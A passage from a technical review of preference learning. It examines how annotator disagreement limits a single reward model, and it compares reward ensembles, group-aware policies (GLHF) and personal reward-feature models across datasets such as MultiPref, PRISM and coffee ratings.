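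Collecting more judgments per item gives a more precise estimate of how the population splits. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgments for each example in their Infinity-Chat dataset. If 60 per cent of people prefer A, the standard error of the estimate is about 10 percentage points with 25 annotators and 24 points with four. But, as the first section showed, even with a perfect estimate of the split we can't tell firm opponents from people who are nearly indifferent.

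Many answers per person can provide evidence of lasting differences between annotators, even without repeated questions. If an annotator's departures from the majority reflect stable preferences rather than random errors, a model fitted to some of that person's answers should predict their departures on other pairs. MultiPref averages about 184 answers per annotator, enough for such a test. Community Alignment also has many conversations per person, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Ali and colleagues' participants rated only five responses each, too few to learn much about an individual.

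The kidney data also offer some evidence that people differ in lasting ways. Models fitted to one person's answers predicted that person's other answers better than a model fitted to everyone's pooled answers did. However, the pooled model was a fine-tuned language model and the personal ones were small neural networks, so the difference in model type may explain part of the result.

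## Experiments that train more than one reward

If annotators differ in lasting ways, a developer can serve them with more than one reward. Researchers have trained small collections of rewards, policies that adapt to the groups a user is known to belong to, and a separate reward for each person. They can estimate what a single reward loses by comparing it with these on the same data.

### Matching the split on every pair

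Halpern and colleagues train an ensemble of rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to 1. For items A and B, the ensemble's predicted share is the total weight of the rewards that favour A:

$$\hat p(A, B) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)].$$

The calibration error is the average squared difference between this prediction and the true share $p(A, B)$ of annotators who prefer A. A single reward can predict only 0 or 1, so if 60 per cent of annotators prefer A, its squared error on that pair is at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$. In general, the squared error is at least $\min(p, 1-p)^2$, which is zero only when all annotators agree. Two rewards with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have no error on this pair if the first prefers A and the second prefers B. But the same weights have to fit every other pair, including those where annotators split 75 to 25.

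An ensemble containing every annotator's own reward would be perfectly calibrated. If each annotator's preferences are linear, every reward in that ensemble is linear too, so linearity doesn't prevent calibration. To get a smaller ensemble, Halpern and colleagues draw $k$ annotators at random and weight their rewards equally. The expected squared error on a pair is then $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some choice of $k$ annotators must do at least as well as the average, so 25 rewards are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points, however large the population is.

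Drawing rewards at random helps less on pairs where a large majority of annotators agree. If a share $p$ holds the majority view, $k$ randomly drawn rewards have a lower expected error than the best single reward only when $k$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. That takes two rewards for a 60 per cent majority, four for 75 per cent and ten for 90 per cent. Choosing the rewards more carefully can work better than drawing them at random, but finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and known shares.

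Another theorem concerns outliers, rewards that disagree with the population far more than necessary. If an ensemble has a calibration error of $\varepsilon$, then for any $b \ge 2$, at most $1/(b-1)$ of its weight belongs to rewards whose disagreement rate with a random annotator exceeds

$$b\,\Phi_{\min} + (b+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest rate any reward can achieve. Removing them leaves an error of at most $(\sqrt\varepsilon + 1/(b-1))^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $b = 5$, this allows an error of 0.12 after the removal. But the cutoff is then above 100 per cent whenever $\Phi_{\min}$ is above 8 per cent, so no reward could count as an outlier. In the kidney data, $\Phi_{\min}$ was at least 16 per cent.

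The generalization theorem is also loose. It guarantees that, with enough training pairs, the measured error approaches the true error plus a constant that arises because each pair has only a few votes. For four linear rewards on 4,096 features, the bound on the gap falls below 0.05 only after about 27 billion pairs. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well ensembles work on datasets of ordinary size.

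### Training on the remaining error

Halpern and colleagues train the rewards one at a time. They fit the first to the observed vote shares, then calculate how far the ensemble's prediction is from the votes on each pair. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and the first reward ranks A first, the prediction is 100 per cent and the remaining error is −0.4. Training then pushes the second reward towards ranking B first on that pair. They recalculate all the weights and add further rewards in the same way, each of which requires another fine-tuning run.

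Ensembles of eight rewards, based on Llama-3-8B, were trained on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, and PersonalLLM, which has ten reward models in place of human annotators. On new prompts from all four datasets, ensembles of two to four rewards had a lower calibration error than any single reward used only to rank could achieve. The gains levelled off at around six rewards.

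In one respect this is a demanding comparison, because the minimum for a single reward assumes that it sides with the majority on every new pair. But an ensemble can beat that minimum without learning anything. Take any reward and its exact opposite, with equal weights. Together they predict a 50 per cent share on every pair, for an error of $(p - \tfrac12)^2$, while the best single reward has an error of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the majority's share. The difference between the two errors is $p - 0.75$, so the datasets' average majority shares are enough to calculate it:

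| Dataset | Labels per pair | Average majority share | Error of always predicting 50%, minus the single-reward minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | −0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | −0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | 76% | +0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 7.6 | 84% | +0.09 |

On MultiPref, an ensemble that had learned nothing would beat the best possible single reward by a wide margin. The Reddit result is stronger evidence, because there always predicting 50 per cent does worse than the best possible single reward.

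The experiment also omits a natural comparison, a single reward used with the Bradley–Terry model to predict shares between 0 and 1. The results therefore measure the loss from using one reward only to rank, not the loss from fitting only one reward.

The trained rewards produced different rankings, though the differences could be mild. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the top responses under five of the rewards were all cautious and varied mainly in length and emphasis. All the candidate responses came from one language model, so few of them were sharply opposed.

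### One policy for overlapping groups

A calibrated ensemble doesn't identify which reward matches which user. Suppose users split 60 to 40 between two responses, and the system picks a reward at random for each request, in proportion to the ensemble's weights. A random user then gets the response they prefer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if the system always follows the majority. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for a 51 to 49 split, where either 49 per cent of users are always unhappy or everyone is unhappy about half the time. A system with access to each user's preference could satisfy everyone.

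Brodkey and colleagues use partial knowledge of this kind, namely which of several predefined groups a user belongs to. People can belong to more than one group, and training a separate policy for every combination would divide the data too finely, since 20 groups have more than a million possible combinations. Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one policy and one weight per group:

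1. For each user, it mixes the policies of that user's groups according to their weights.
2. The user compares two responses, and the method adjusts the policies of all those groups in favour of the winner.
3. It raises a group's weight if the comparison suggests that the group's own policy would have beaten the mixture.
4. The final policy averages the mixtures from every round of training.

With enough comparisons, no fixed policy beats the GLHF policy more than half the time on average within any group. Each group therefore gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the whole population. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a single policy. A group's distortion is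 close to 1 when its members nearly agree, even if other groups have different preferences.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six groups were the whole population and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, without noise, and then used other people's ratings to calculate each group's average utility. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group, averaged over many runs, along with a second study described below:

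| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every item equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, group information reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.25 to 1.08 with the same learning algorithm. However, a uniform policy, which serves every coffee equally often and needs no data, achieved four fifths of GLHF's improvement over Nash learning. The two methods that learned one policy for everybody raised the population's average utility but left several groups worse off than the uniform policy did.

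The theorem doesn't explain these results. With about 3,000 comparisons, its allowance for sampling error is larger than the largest possible winning margin for a group of half the respondents, and its guarantee on utility disappears without noise. When the researchers added moderate Bradley–Terry noise, GLHF still did better than Nash learning (1.09 against 1.27). They chose the coffee groups by judgment, based partly on a reserved sample of the data, so other groupings might benefit less.

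In the second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The uniform policy did badly because two of the six answers were wrong. Both studies use a short, fixed list of items and no linear reward. They measure how much is lost by giving everyone the same policy, but the choices are simulated, and neither study tests whether the method works on responses that a language model writes to new prompts.

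### Personal weights on shared features

A reward trained for a group misses differences among its members. Another approach gives each person their own preference weights over a shared set of learned features. The developer learns the features and the training annotators' weights together, then keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights for each new user, using ordinary logistic regression. Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same basic design at about the same time. *FaST* (2025) also learns only the personal weights, on features that each have their own frozen reward model.

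A few answers are useful only if the list of features is short, since four answers would reveal very little about a vector of 4,096 weights. With two features, a person's preference vector could point anywhere on a circle. Each well-chosen comparison, answered without noise, halves the possible range, so four answers narrow it to an arc of 22.5 degrees. The middle of that arc is at most 11.25 degrees from the person's true direction, so by the wedge formula, an estimate placed there would disagree with the person on at most about 6 per cent of pairs.

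LoRe offers the clearest test of whether it matters that a reward is single or that it is linear. Bose and colleagues start with a frozen 4,096-feature embedding and learn a few base rewards, each a weighted sum of those features. A personal reward is a weighted average of the base rewards, so it is linear in the embedding too. The pooled reward in the comparison is linear in the same 4,096 features. These are the shares of new choices that each predicted correctly, averaged over the training annotators and new users:

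| Data | Answers from each new user | Pooled reward | Personal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Reddit, 100 answers per training annotator | 50 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Reddit, 150 answers per training annotator | 50 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, similar simulated users | 9 | 93.2% | 96.0% |

The PRISM and Reddit choices come from real people, so the gains of 3 to 8.5 percentage points are the best evidence here that a single reward loses accuracy in practice. They may overstate the loss, because part of the gap could come from how the two methods handle scarce data. The PRISM rewards had only about 2,500 training comparisons for 4,096 features, so a pooled fit could reproduce nearly all the training answers and still predict new ones badly. On the Reddit data, training on 50% more answers raised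 the pooled reward's accuracy by 3.7 points and halved its disadvantage.

Bose and colleagues don't report a control that gives everybody the same average weights on LoRe's base rewards, which would show how much of the gain comes from the base rewards themselves. But they found that accuracy for new users rose steadily as those users gave more answers. Better base rewards alone would not have that effect, so at least some of the gain must come from personal weights.

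### How many answers, and from whom

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated annotators who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With ten answers from each of 500 new annotators, the model predicted about 70 per cent of their other choices, and with 30 answers from each it adapted well. If likes and dislikes are equally common and independent, any set of tastes is as common as its opposite, so any single reward, linear or not, is right only half the time on average.

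They also tried adding personal weights to an ordinary pooled reward model after training, by refitting only its last layer to each user's ten answers. This did no better than the pooled reward, and they concluded that features learned without annotators' identities don't capture how people differ. Another possible explanation is that ten answers are too few to fit a full last layer, which has many more weights than the 32 in their own model. Either way, a developer who stores only anonymous answers may find it hard to personalize the reward later.

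For a fixed reward model, Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between its average loss on the training data and on the whole population. With $m$ annotators who each give $n$ answers, the main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}/n + V_{\text{between}}}{m}},$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one person's answers and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss across people. More answers per person reduce only the first variance, so the bound favours recruiting as many people as possible and asking each of them one question. But one answer per person can't reveal how people differ, as earlier sections showed. A developer needs many annotators and also several answers from each.

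The annotators must also differ from one another. If everyone in the training data weights two features in the same ratio, their choices can't separate those features, and the trained model can't represent the preferences of a new user with a different ratio. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when preference data from different users can identify the shared features that matter for decisions.

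Shenfeld and colleagues reduced the number of questions by choosing them adaptively. Their method finds the direction in which the user's weights are most uncertain, then has a language model write two responses that differ in that direction. They found little benefit from using more than about six features, which makes this more practical than it would be in a full embedding. With 15 chosen questions, the method did as well as with more than 40 random ones. In a test where language models played the users, personal weights raised a standard measure of accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent over a pooled reward for users with fewer than ten answers. The method requires several people to judge the same responses, which PRISM doesn't have, so the researchers filled in synthetic judgments.

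They also recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, from which the method learned their weights, and then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o response and one adapted to those weights. The volunteers chose the adapted response 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent). This is evidence that weights learned from a few answers can guide a language model to write responses that people like. It doesn't show how much worse a single reward would do, because the volunteers didn't see responses adapted to a pooled reward, and some of the adaptations might have pleased almost anyone.

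### Singleness or linearity

In these experiments, using a single reward seems to reduce accuracy more than requiring rewards to be linear. LoRe's linear personal rewards beat a pooled reward on the same features. Bose and colleagues also found that LoRe was right 71.0 per cent of the time on PRISM, compared with 61.4 and 64.9 per cent for two nonlinear personal methods. In Barreto and colleagues' tests, nonlinear personal models did poorly with ten answers per user, probably because they had too many parameters. These results fit the earlier lower bound on a single reward's error, which applies however flexible the reward is.

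None of the studies compares a linear and a nonlinear pooled reward on the same data, so they don't directly measure how much worse a pooled reward performs when it has to be linear. Barreto and colleagues' rewards are linear only in their final features, which a neural network learns from the text. Training shapes those features so that a weighted sum will fit people's choices. Personal weights work well on these features, but that isn't evidence that a weighted sum of any fixed list of features would work as well.

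Overall accuracy can also hide the difference that personal weights make. In many ordinary pairs, nearly everybody prefers the same response, and a pooled reward predicts those preferences well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) excludes such pairs and tests reward models on responses of equal general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's needs. Leading reward models did badly on this test.

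### User data and shared decisions

Personal rewards require data that anonymous pooling does not. During training, the developer must know which answers came from the same person, although a pseudonym is enough. The system then has to store each user's weights, which could reveal something as sensitive as a preference for religious answers. GLHF requires each user's group memberships both in training and in use. Pairwise calibration requires neither linked answers nor group memberships, but it gives the developer no way to match rewards to users.

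Someone who answers no questions has no personal weights. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which concerns image generation, represents each user's weights as a part shared by all users plus a personal deviation, and penalizes large deviations. The weights of a user who answers few questions therefore stay close to the shared ones. People who prefer not to share their data would in effect still share a single reward.

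Personalization can also go further than a developer wants. Halpern and colleagues favour small ensembles partly because tailoring a model to each person could reinforce their biases, and they suggest that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer may be better than one that mirrors anyone's views. Some features shouldn't depend on individual taste. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can add handcrafted features for qualities such as safety, and a developer could give those the same weight for everybody.

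Some decisions have a single outcome that everyone must share. A donated kidney goes to one patient, and a self-driving car has to follow one rule in traffic, even if the people consulted disagree. Using a randomly chosen person's reward for each decision would give every group its share over time, but two patients with identical needs could be treated differently by chance. The alternative is to combine the personal rewards, as Lee and colleagues did for food donations. The angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda also require each person's or group's preferences, so personal rewards can make a shared decision fairer even when people can't each have their own.
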